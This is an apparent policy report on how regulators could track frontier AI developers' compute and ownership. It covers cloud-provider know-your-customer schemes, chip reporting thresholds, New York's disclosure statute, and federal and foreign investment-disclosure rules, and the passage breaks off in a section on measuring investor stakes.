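Suppose a developer wants to use 40,000 H100s in Virginia. Nvidia designs the chips and another company manufactures them, almost certainly TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced logic chips. An assembler builds them into servers. Investors set up a special-purpose company to buy the servers, borrow against them, and lease them to a compute provider. The provider installs them in someone else's building and rents the computing power to the developer. The company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, under the $63 billion deal of October 2026, has a role similar to that of the special-purpose company.

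Each company typically knows a different part of the story:

| Company | How many chips? | Who uses them? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Yes, for everything it sells | Sometimes, if it dealt with the developer directly | Rarely |
| Server assembler | Yes, for this order | Usually only the buyer and the delivery address | No |
| Special-purpose company | Yes | The provider, and the developer if lenders depend on its payments | Only in outline |
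| Data-centre owner | Roughly, from power and floor space | The provider | No |
| Compute provider | Yes, and for how many hours | Its customer, but perhaps not who is behind the customer | Can often infer it |
| Developer | Yes, across all its suppliers | Yes | Yes |

The compute provider knows more about a customer's compute use than anyone except the developer. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider can roughly estimate how many operations a customer performed from the billing records it already keeps. A customer can hardly falsify the number of chips it rented, though it can give a false name or address.

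Providers have to infer what customers use their compute for. A customer is probably training a large model if it rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, keeps them steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services. But classifying workloads automatically is less reliable than billing, and even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake sent a false report to a regulator. A provider also can't tell which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data.

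### Seller, holder or user

Sellers would be the easiest filers to supervise because there are few of them. They would also report buyers who had never heard of the rule or hoped to avoid it. But a seller's knowledge goes out of date soon after delivery. If the special-purpose company ends its lease with the Virginia provider and finds another tenant, Nvidia may not hear about it.

The holder knows where the chips are and who is renting them now. A law would have to define "holder" carefully, because when a special-purpose company owns the chips and a provider runs them, each could claim that the other should file. The provider is the better choice, because a special-purpose company may have no technical staff and can't see who logs in. The provider's report should still name the legal owner, since lenders and financial supervisors will want to know.

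Only the user knows how much compute it gets from all its suppliers and what it is doing with the chips. The user also has the strongest reason not to disclose this, and a foreign user may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. A company such as Google, which trains models on its own chips, is both the holder and the user. Heim and colleagues would treat these companies as compute providers too, so that none could avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

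The provider should probably file the main report, and the seller should file a list of deliveries to check it against. The user would file only if its total across all providers passed the threshold. Some chips would appear in three filings, but very few companies operate at this scale.

### Know-your-customer checks for compute providers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies renting out AI compute in the United States should have to establish who their customers are, as banks have long had to do. The duty would apply once a customer's total use passed a set number of operations, initially about the number used to train models such as GPT-4.

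Providers would keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and a customer used 40,000 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the warnings would come after about 37 and 59 days. The customer would reach the threshold after 73 days, and the provider would have to cut off its access if identity checks were still incomplete. The count would overstate the compute used to train any one model. Egan and Heim thought a developer's total use could be two to four times what the final training run takes.

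They expected few borderline cases because most customers use far less compute than the threshold and a few use far more. Customers also normally negotiate threshold-sized orders with the provider's sales staff, so the provider would know about such an order well before the first warning.

The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, a general statement of purpose and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets the compute. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official "high-risk" profile. Possible signs of high risk include being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding, or requesting much more compute than current leading models need. The provider would therefore keep records on an American laboratory with clear ownership and an ordinary order, but would not report it. To serve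 as a disclosure threshold, the scheme would have to require providers to automatically report every customer above the threshold.

Egan and Heim identified several ways around the checks. A customer can hide behind a shell company or state a purpose that the provider can't verify. It can also divide its work among several providers, who might break antitrust law if they compared customer lists. A technique called private set intersection could help by letting two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest. It would be simpler for every provider to report to one agency and let the agency add up the figures.

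The 2024 paper, which Egan and Heim wrote with six other researchers, proposed more duties for providers. They would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators, and sometimes enforce the rules. For example, a provider might refuse to start a large training job until the developer proved it had notified the government. The paper also recommended checks on American customers, because a dangerous model could come from a domestic laboratory. These wider powers carry more risk than a reporting duty. A provider that wrongly refuses access can stop a customer's work, and some providers compete with the developers they serve. The researchers expected strict American rules to drive customers abroad unless other countries adopted similar ones.

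#### The Commerce Department's proposal

The US government took up part of the idea in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the size of the order. It would also have required them to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department was to set the technical criteria for such models separately.

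A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction after it took place, or after learning of it. If a foreign company resold the provider's service, it would have had 15 days to tell the provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report would have identified the customer's ultimate beneficial owner, the source of payment, the estimated number of operations, the type of chip and the expected start and end dates.

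Several worked examples in the draft showed who should file. In one, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, and the company must report the training rather than the building's owner. In another, an American company buys shares in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The investment itself would have been reportable if the American company had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a large model. Few other compute rules connect a supplier's investment with the computing power it provides.

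The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. At $1.95 an hour each, 40,000 H100s cost about $683 million a year, so a provider that failed to report a one-year rental could have owed almost $1.4 billion. The September 2024 draft on clusters relied on a law with a maximum fine of $10,000.

Cloud companies would have had trouble answering some of the questions, such as whether anyone had gained unauthorised access to model weights in the past four years. The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their models. That is reasonable for facts only the customer knows, but providers should have to use their own billing records for the amount of compute.

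The proposal never became a regulation, as far as the public record shows. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, still listed it as proposed in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The identity checks came from an earlier order, which Trump signed in January 2021. WilmerHale pointed out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, but the export rule of November 2026 now requires checks on the customers of data centres abroad. No federal rule requires an American provider to report an American customer that rents 40,000 chips.

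### One developer, three providers

Now suppose the developer also rents 40,000 H100s from a provider in Ohio and 40,000 from one in Texas, for a total of 120,000 including those in Virginia. The Ohio and Texas providers own their chips. An investment firm owns the special-purpose company that owns the Virginia chips, and it also controls the Texas provider. None of these companies has any other AI chips.

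The table shows who would report at two possible thresholds. The higher threshold is the 2023 order's 10^20 operations per second, counted at 8 bits.

| What the rule counts | Reports above 16,000 H100s | Reports above 50,500 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips each company owns | Ohio provider, Texas provider and special-purpose company, 40,000 each | None |
| Chips owned by companies under common control | Ohio provider, 40,000; investment firm, 80,000 | Investment firm, 80,000 |
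| Chips a customer can use, as reported by each provider | Ohio, Texas and Virginia providers, 40,000 each | None |
| Chips a customer can use, as reported by the customer | Developer, 120,000 | Developer, 120,000 |

An ownership rule leaves out the Virginia provider and doesn't require anyone to name the developer. Extending it to companies under common control adds the investment firm, which is useful to a competition authority but of little help to an official looking for large training runs, who would need a rule based on access to identify the developer.

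Who files matters as much as what they count. If a developer splits its compute equally among three providers, none of them reports it at the higher threshold because each sees only a third of the total. At the lower threshold, all three report it, and an agency can add the figures together. The threshold for providers should therefore be well below the amount of compute that worries the regulator, perhaps a third or a quarter of it.

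The developer could still avoid an access rule by renting through three subsidiaries, each with 40,000 chips. At the higher threshold, none of them would have to file unless the rule also added together the chips of companies under common control. The access and common-control tests work best together, so that a group reports everything its members can use.

Drafters then have to define control. Like the bank rules, the Commerce draft and Egan and Heim both set the threshold at 25% ownership or substantial control. That definition would probably cover a wholly owned subsidiary, but a partner with a 24% stake and a long-term contract could argue that it has no control. The filer should have to disclose both shareholdings and agreements to share compute.

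A threshold that counts total operations leaves another gap. The developer could train on the Ohio chips for about 24 days, move a saved copy of the model to Texas for another 24 and finish in Virginia. The three stages would total 10^26 operations, but each provider would record only a third of them, too few to trigger even the 50% warning. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommended that providers measure the computing speed available to a customer as well as the customer's total operations. With 40,000 H100s, the developer would be above the lower speed threshold from the first day.

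If every party filed, the special-purpose company and the three providers would each report 40,000 chips, and the developer would report 120,000. The total would be 280,000, more than twice the actual number. Each report should therefore state whether the filer owns, operates or uses the chips, and identify the site and the other parties, so that the agency counts each chip once.

### Contract, delivery or first use

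The date of the report depends on the trigger event. Suppose the three rentals proceed as follows:

| | Contract | Delivery of the chips | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | January 2027 | October 2027 | December 2027 |
| Texas | March 2027 | January 2028 | February 2028 |
| Virginia | June 2027 | April 2028 | June 2028 |
| Developer passes 16,000 H100s | January 2027 | October 2027 | December 2027 |
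| Developer passes 50,500 H100s | March 2027 | January 2028 | February 2028 |

A contract trigger gives 11 months more notice than a first-use trigger at either threshold. But it also counts compute that may arrive late or never. Anthropic, for example, can cancel most of its SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice.

The contract may also be signed before anyone knows who will use the servers. The special-purpose company might order its servers in February 2027, lease them to the Virginia provider in May and learn about the developer in June. A report in February would give an early and accurate count of the chips but could not identify the user.

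Delivery is easier to verify, because the seller, the carrier and the data centre all have records of it. Renters never take delivery, so the nearest equivalent for a rental is the date the provider makes the chips available. First use is simple to confirm from billing records, but training may have started by then.

A regulator could require both a short notice when the contract is signed, listing committed and optional amounts separately, and a confirmation when the chips arrive or become available. The filer would then report any change of user. The Commerce draft had a similar provision, under which a transaction that was not reportable at the start became reportable if later changes meant that the model could meet the technical conditions.

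The filer should also count all the chips it has on order or in use, instead of testing each contract separately. Otherwise the developer could sign eight contracts for 15,000 chips each and never pass the 16,000-chip threshold.

### How to find a missing report

If the Virginia provider doesn't file, the agency could notice by comparing sellers' reports with holders' reports. For example, if Nvidia and the assemblers report deliveries of 120,000 chips and the holders account for only 80,000, the agency can look up who bought the rest. The seller's record identifies the special-purpose company, and that company's lease identifies the provider.

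*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining customer checks with a chip registry like the one Sastry and colleagues described. It also proposes verifying where the chips are after sale, which would help an agency find any that a buyer had moved without reporting it.

Totals will never match perfectly, because some chips are in transit, in storage or broken, and a buyer may have resold others. Serial numbers would help, because the agency could look for particular chips instead of explaining a difference between two large totals. It would still lose track of chips that a buyer resold to someone who did not file.

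Without any disclosure filings, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The facilities it identified held only 15% of the total, but it was looking only for large sites, so a government could locate more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the other 4.5 million is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips without a known owner, enough for 25 sites the size of the one in Virginia.

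Comparing providers' reports with users' reports can reveal discrepancies. If three providers report renting a total of 120,000 chips to a developer that reports renting 80,000, somebody has made a mistake or concealed something. The comparison fails if a provider and its customer agree not to report, or if the customer rents under another name.

Electricity records can expose a site that neither of them reports. With cooling and other overheads, the 40,000 H100s in Virginia would draw about 73 megawatts. The load is also unusually steady, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. From its electricity bill alone, the Virginia site would look like an average mine. A site that generated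 its own power might not appear in the utility's records at all.

Satellite images can help tell such sites apart by their cooling equipment, and an agency can use them without permission. But the method is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, so the provider could become much harder to find by splitting its chips among eight buildings, with 5,000 chips and about 9 megawatts in each. It would then lose some of the fast connections that make a single cluster useful for training.

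Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building or who rents them. If the Virginia site belonged to a well-known data-centre company, the agency would already know that the site existed, but not that it held 40,000 AI chips or that one developer was using them all. An inspector could trace the servers' serial numbers to the special-purpose company, but would need the provider's contracts or billing records to identify the developer.

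## Which rules already reveal who owns frontier developers?

Reports on chips would show an official what a developer can train, but the official would need ownership records to learn who paid for the chips and who appoints the developer's board. American law already requires many such records, mostly under rules meant to protect shareholders, prevent harmful mergers or keep foreign governments away from sensitive technology. Only one of these rules is specifically for frontier developers, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

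### New York's section 1428

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The developer, not its investors, files the statement, which lists the developer's names and addresses, three contact people and its larger owners.

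A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only current beneficial owners of 50% or more.

Suppose a developer has investors with stakes of 30%, 12% and 6%, and another investor sold an 8% stake two years ago. The developer's statement names all four while it is private, but if it lists its shares and nothing else changes, its next statement names none of them. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it will start under the 50% rule. Legislators may have reasoned that federal securities law takes over once a company is listed, but the federal ownership reports cover only voting shares, so a large investor without votes can be missing from both those reports and the developer's statement.

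The two lists overlap when a public company owns a private developer. The 5% list applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is private, and the 50% list applies if the parent is publicly traded. Read literally, the rules require such a developer to file both. If the parent owned 80% of the developer and a sovereign fund owned 20%, the fund would appear only on the 5% list, so a developer that filed only the 50% list would not disclose the fund's stake.

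The New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act does not define "beneficially own" or "interest". An investor with 8% of the capital and no votes could have an 8% interest or none, depending on whether "interest" refers to capital or votes. A founder with 2% of the capital and 30% of the votes could likewise have a 2% or a 30% interest. The state could settle this by regulation, since the act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

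Another slip affects foreign governments. The list of current owners covers "persons or entities", but the list of former owners covers only "persons", which in this act excludes governments. A foreign ministry that held 10% directly would probably be on the first list, but it might not have to appear on the second after selling its stake.

#### Renewal and penalties

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. If an investor buys 6% of a private developer in March 2027, the developer should probably file again, because its list of owners is out of date. But the section sets no deadline in days and does not define a material change. A developer that considered the purchase immaterial could wait until its next regular filing, which might be almost two years later.

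The penalty for failing to file, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Senator Warner's data-centre bill would allow up to a hundred times as much for a knowing failure to report.

Two other provisions may matter more. A developer without a current statement is barred from operating its model in New York. If a large developer fails to publish or "transmit" a required document, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A court would have to decide whether filing a disclosure statement counts as transmitting a document. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

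#### What the state publishes

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, leaving out the contact details. The section neither requires nor forbids it to publish the owners' names.

A journalist could ask for those names under the state's freedom of information law. The RAISE Act exempts safety-incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from that law, but the exemption does not mention ownership statements. The developer could still argue that releasing the names would reveal trade secrets or harm its competitive position, both general grounds for refusal in New York, but nobody can test this until the first statements arrive.

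#### How to file

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The new office, DIGIT, runs it. According to the National Law Review's account of the instructions, a developer creates an account, confirms that its representative has authority to act for it, and submits the statement. The department has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's account covers deadlines and renewals, but not how a developer should calculate a 5% interest.

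WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that the state would also charge filers assessments to fund the office. The act divides these "pro rata" but doesn't specify the basis. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would owe $2 million. Refusing to register would not avoid the charge, because the state can recover unpaid assessments along with the daily penalty.

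### Federal rules compared

Federal law has no equivalent for frontier developers, but six general rules can each reveal some of their owners:

| Rule | Present threshold | What counts | Who files | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-shareholder reports (Schedules 13D and 13G) | More than 5% of a class | Registered voting shares | Investor | Yes |
| Ownership tables in prospectuses and annual filings | More than 5% of a class, plus all directors and top executives | Voting shares for outsiders, all shares for managers | Company | Yes |
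| Holder-count test | Over $10 million in assets and 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors | Holders of record of any class of equity | Company | Yes |
| Merger notification | More than $133.9 million | Voting shares held after the purchase | Investor and company | No |
| Foreign-investment review | 25% of votes for some state-backed investors, and no minimum for some technologies | Votes, access and influence | Investor and company | No |
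| Corporate Transparency Act | 25%, or substantial control | Foreign companies registered in a US state | Company | No |

An accredited investor is one that securities law treats as able to bear the risk of private deals, usually because of wealth or professional knowledge.

#### The 5% reports

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a registered class of voting shares to report it. An investor who may want to influence the company must file Schedule 13D within five business days, disclosing its identity, the source of its money, its intentions and any contracts it has concerning the shares. It must amend the report within two business days if these facts change materially.

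Passive investors can file the shorter Schedule 13G. Most institutions, such as pension funds, must file it within 45 days after the end of the quarter in which their stake passed 5%. A fund that bought its stake on 2 January might report it in mid-May.

A beneficial owner, for these purposes, is anyone with the power to vote the shares or to sell them. An investor must also count shares it has a right to acquire within 60 days. Suppose a company has 100 million voting shares, and an investor holds 4 million plus notes convertible into another 3 million. If it can convert the notes next week, it has 7 million out of a possible 103 million, or 6.8%, and must report. If it cannot convert until next year, it has 4% and normally reports nothing. Investors who agree to act together count as one, so two funds with 3% each must report if they have agreed on how to vote.

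The largest gap is in Rule 13d-1, which excludes any class of non-voting shares. An investor could own all of such a class, worth a third of the company, without filing a report. The exclusion fits the original purpose of these reports, which Congress added in 1968 to warn shareholders and managers of takeovers, because nobody can take over a company with non-voting shares. But it means the reports may not show an official which supplier or foreign fund a developer depends on for money.

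#### Prospectuses and annual filings

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a table of its owners in the prospectus and update it every year in its annual report or in the papers for its shareholders' meeting. The table lists every outsider known to own more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so an outside investor who owns nearly all of the non-voting shares may not appear. Directors and the highest-paid executives are listed however little they own, and the table includes their holdings in every class of equity.

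A related-party rule also requires the company to describe any transaction above $120,000 in which an owner of more than 5% has a material interest. This could reveal a chip supplier that is also a shareholder, but owning non-voting shares does not bring a supplier under the rule. The supplier's contracts may still become public, because the company must file material contracts and describe its main risks. However, the company can redact immaterial terms that it treats as confidential.

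In the prospectus for its first public offering, a company must also list its private share sales over the previous three years, with the dates, the amounts and either the buyers' names or a description of the type of buyer. "Accredited investors" is an acceptable description, so the list often shows how much money came in without naming the investors.

#### When a private company must report

None of this applies to a private company until it has enough shareholders to require registration. A company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of its shares once that class has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. It then has to publish regular reports, and the 5% rule applies to its voting shares. Employees who received their shares as pay generally don't count towards the 2,000 and 500 thresholds. Holders of non-voting shares do, although non-voting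 shares don't count towards the 5% test.

A holder of record is a name in the company's share register. A fund that buys shares for 5,000 clients counts as one holder, unless the company knows that the main purpose of the arrangement is to avoid registration. A developer with $50 billion in assets and 1,900 wealthy holders can stay private, while a company with $11 million in assets and 2,000 holders cannot. The number of owners has little to do with a company's importance to national security, or even to the financial system.

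The rule is slow as well. The company counts its holders on the last day of its financial year and then has 120 days to register. If it passed 2,000 holders in March 2027 and its financial year was the calendar year, it would have to register by 29 April 2028, about 13 months later.

Private companies that rely on the most common exemption for private fundraising must file a short public notice, called Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. It shows the size of the offering, the amount sold, and the number of investors, but not who they are. A company can also use a different exemption that requires no notice. Requiring Form D to name investors above some size would create a basic disclosure rule, at least for developers that file it.

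### Merger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 covers private companies as well as public ones. An investor that will hold more than $133.9 million of a company's voting shares after a purchase may have to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, normally for 30 days, before closing the deal. The size of the parties affects this duty only for holdings of up to $535.5 million. Both thresholds are for 2026, and the Commission adjusts them every year.

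The investor counts the shares it already holds, so it cannot stay below the threshold by buying in instalments. If it has $100 million of voting shares and wants to buy another $50 million, the total of $150 million exceeds the threshold even though neither purchase does on its own.

An investor can stay below the notification threshold by buying non-voting shares, even $10 billion worth. Buying notes that convert into voting shares also requires no notification. The investor may have to notify the agencies before converting the notes, but the developer may have been spending the money for years by then.

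An investor is also exempt if it buys a stake of 10% or less "solely for the purpose of investment". In a company worth $500 billion, that stake could be worth $50 billion. The agencies interpret the exemption narrowly, so an investor that wants a board seat or competes with the company should not rely on it. If the developer is a limited liability company, as some young companies are, the investor must notify the agencies only if it gains the right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the company dissolves.

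Failure to notify can cost more than $53,000 a day, over 50 times New York's penalty. But the law keeps the filings confidential except in legal proceedings, so the public learns almost nothing about ownership from them. Officials in other departments can't rely on them either, because Congress set up the filings for merger enforcement, not as a general register.

### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, can review a foreign investment and recommend that the president block it. Most investors file voluntarily because approval protects the deal from a later challenge. Filing is mandatory in two situations, and is due at least 30 days before the deal closes.

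Under the first test, an investor must file if a foreign government holds 49% or more of its votes and it acquires 25% or more of the votes in a company with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. This test would require a fund wholly owned by a foreign government to file for a 25% voting stake in such a company, but not for a 24% stake.

The second situation concerns companies that produce or develop critical technologies, which are mainly technologies under certain export controls. If exporting the technology to the investor would need a licence, the investor must file when it gains control, a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in certain decisions. The size of the stake does not matter, so an investor with 1% and an observer seat could be covered, while one with 15% and none of these rights would not.

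The committee's rules do not mention frontier models, so whether a frontier developer falls into this group depends on its technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and their developers would probably have counted as critical-technology companies. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule, which removed the clearest reason a foreign investor in a frontier developer would have to file.

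The maximum penalty for missing a mandatory filing is $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, which even a very large fund would take seriously. Like the merger agencies, the committee keeps what it receives confidential. It has no duty to keep a list of foreign holdings that fall outside its rules.

### Beneficial-ownership registers

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to reveal who owns or controls American shell companies. Under the original rules, most small companies had to tell the Treasury's FinCEN about everyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they can leave out American owners.

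The later exemption for US companies removed little information about frontier developers themselves, because the 2021 act already exempted large operating companies, broadly those with an American office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in US sales. The later exemption matters more for the companies around a developer. For example, a Delaware company that investors form to buy a developer's shares, or to own the chips it leases, may have no employees or sales. The 2021 act would have required many such companies to name their owners, although funds run by registered advisers were generally exempt.

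An official who wants to know who owns one of these companies now has to ask the company, its bank or the state where it was formed. Banks still identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, but they keep that information in their own records.

Britain, by contrast, requires most private companies to name anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, and Companies House, the official company registry, publishes the names. Anyone can look up who owns an American developer's British subsidiary, but the registry will often list only another company in the same group.

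### American investors in Chinese developers

The US rule on outbound investment is the closest existing model for a disclosure threshold on AI investors. It requires American investors to notify the Treasury about certain stakes in Chinese companies, and training compute is one of the tests for which stakes must be reported. The rule also covers semiconductors and quantum technology. The Treasury issued it in 2024 under an executive order of August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025.

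For AI developers in China, Hong Kong and Macau, the compute thresholds work as follows:

| Compute used to train the AI system | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 operations | Nothing, on this test |
| More than 10^23, up to 10^25 | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing |
| More than 10^25 | Not invest |

The ban starts at 10^24 for a system trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Other tests depend on the system's intended use. For example, the rule bans investment in systems meant exclusively for military use and requires notification for those meant to control robots.

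The lower threshold, 10^23 operations, is a thousandth of the American definition of a frontier model. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s need about three days to perform 10^23 operations and about ten months to perform 10^25. The notification range therefore includes many developers far from the frontier, while Americans are barred from investing in the leading ones.

The rule sets no general minimum stake, so buying even 1% of a private Chinese developer can require a notice. Buying a convertible note can too, because the rule counts rights to acquire shares later. If the original purchase was not covered, converting the note requires a notice. Ordinary savers don't have to give notice, because the rule exempts purchases of publicly traded securities and investments of up to $2 million in a fund as a limited partner.

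The investor has to find out how much compute the developer used. The investor is responsible for what it knew and for what it would have learned through a reasonable inquiry, so a careful investor asks the developer for a figure and has it confirmed in the contract. An investor who learns only after closing that the deal was covered has 30 days from then to notify the Treasury. The Treasury therefore depends on the developer's own count, and it is uncertain what belongs in a training total.

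Congress wrote the outbound investment programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence act signed on 18 December 2025. The Act extends the programme beyond China to countries such as Russia and Iran, and adds hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the technologies it covers. The Treasury has 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to write new regulations. The existing rule, including its compute thresholds, applies until the new regulations take effect.

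The rule does not reveal who owns an American developer, but its method would be easy to apply domestically. A domestic version could require any investor, American or foreign, to notify the Treasury within 30 days of buying into a company that has trained a model above a stated number of operations. Because it would count non-voting shares and convertible notes from the start, it would avoid the main gap in the securities and merger rules. Unlike a threshold for chip purchases, however, it would miss a new laboratory with $3 billion and no trained model.

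### Investment screening in Britain and Europe

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 names AI as one of 17 sensitive sectors. An investor in any of them must get government approval before its holding passes 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a qualifying company. It also needs approval before gaining enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution. British and foreign investors alike must notify the government.

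The act counts shares and votes separately. It measures shares by their nominal value, the fixed amount assigned to each when the company creates it, so buying 30% of the share capital requires notification even if those shares have no votes. An investor with an equally large non-voting stake in an American developer could avoid both the 5% reports and merger notification. But the 25% threshold is high for a company worth hundreds of billions, and nominal value can differ substantially from economic value.

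The regulations also define AI narrowly. As first written in 2021, they covered only AI work for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A developer of general-purpose models would probably qualify under cyber security, but it would have to check. If an investor completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is legally void, which is a much stronger incentive to file than a daily fine. The government publishes its final orders but not the notifications.

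The European Union leaves decisions on foreign investment to its member states. Its 2019 screening regulation lists AI among the technologies they may consider and sets up a system for sharing information, but it sets no threshold. In December 2025 the EU's lawmakers agreed on a replacement that will require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive sectors, including AI.

Germany requires notification when a buyer from outside the EU acquires 20% of the votes in a company that develops AI for specified uses, such as cyberattacks or surveillance. France includes AI in its list of critical technologies and requires approval when a non-European investor passes 25% of the votes, or 10% if the company is publicly traded. French rules are therefore stricter for a developer after it goes public, whereas New York's become looser.

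These rules help only when the investment is in a European company. A fund that buys 10% of an American developer may never have to notify a European government, even if millions of Europeans use the developer's models.

### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

All the rules so far concern shares or control of a company, but much of the money for AI is debt from lenders who may own no shares. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), in June 2026 to find out how much of this debt the financial system holds. The bill is now with the Senate Banking Committee, where Warren is the senior member of the minority party. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, although the senators could reintroduce it.

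The proposed AI Bubble Transparency Act would direct the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury body that collects data on risks to the financial system, to order reports from financial companies within 180 days of enactment. *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), a summary by the hedge fund trade body AIMA, gives banks, insurers and funds as examples. These companies would report their exposure to the debt and equity of businesses that support AI infrastructure, including chip makers, data centres, cloud companies and model developers.

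For each debt, a company would report the borrower or counterparty, the amount, interest rate, term and collateral, and the borrower's revenue and total liabilities. The U.S. Senate text lists similar details for equity but omits the name of the company that issued the shares. An analyst could often guess the name from the company's sector, revenue and market value, because there are few frontier developers. The office could also ask for the name, because the bill lets its director require any other information needed to evaluate the exposure.

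The director could exempt small financial companies, including banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and any financial company with less than $500 million of exposure across all its AI-related holdings. A fund with $300 million in one developer and $300 million in a chip maker would be over that limit. But if 20 funds each had $400 million in the same developer, all 20 could be exempt, and the office would miss $8 billion of investment.

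A larger omission comes from the term "financial company". The bill would amend the Financial Stability Act of 2010, which uses the term for businesses organised under American law that are mainly engaged in finance. Amazon, Google and Broadcom are not mainly engaged in finance, and a foreign sovereign fund is not organised under American law. Several of the most important investors in frontier developers would therefore have nothing to report, although banks would have to report lending to them.

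The bill might also fail to reveal who is ultimately responsible for a debt. In Anthropic's $63 billion chip lease, a bank would name the collateral and the company that borrows the money. The listed items do not include a guarantor, such as Broadcom, or the tenant whose payments support the loan, so the office would have to add them.

Americans for Financial Reform argues in *AFR Endorses the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) that private funds finance much of the industry's growth while hiding the details from regulators and the public. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026), the bill's sponsors complained of "shadowy forms of debt". These are good reasons to collect the data, but a new law may not be necessary. A January letter to the Treasury Secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), had already urged officials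 to work with the Office of Financial Research to compel the data. The bill relies on the office's existing power to do so and would require the office to use it.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, would publish its findings within a year of enactment. If the office used its full 180 days to send the order, about six months would remain to gather and analyse the data and write the report. The public would see only the report, while the leaders of two congressional committees would receive all the data unredacted.

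The bill provides for only one survey, which could be out of date before the council finished its report. Anthropic's published commitments grew by more than $5 billion within weeks in November 2026. A supervisor would need the same figures every quarter to see which lenders were becoming more exposed.

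## How should the size of an investor's stake be measured?

After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Amazon owned about 11%, 15% or 24% of the company, depending on whether one counts Amazon's unconverted notes and the shares that employees had not yet received. It held none of the votes. Existing ownership rules use different measures, and each leaves out some very large investors.

### Amazon and Google in the prospectus

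The stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google come from Anthropic's 17 November amendment to its prospectus, made the day before it priced its shares. According to Asianet Newsable, Amazon would hold 33.9% of the non-voting Class N shares and Google 31.6%, and converting all its notes would give Amazon 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of the company.

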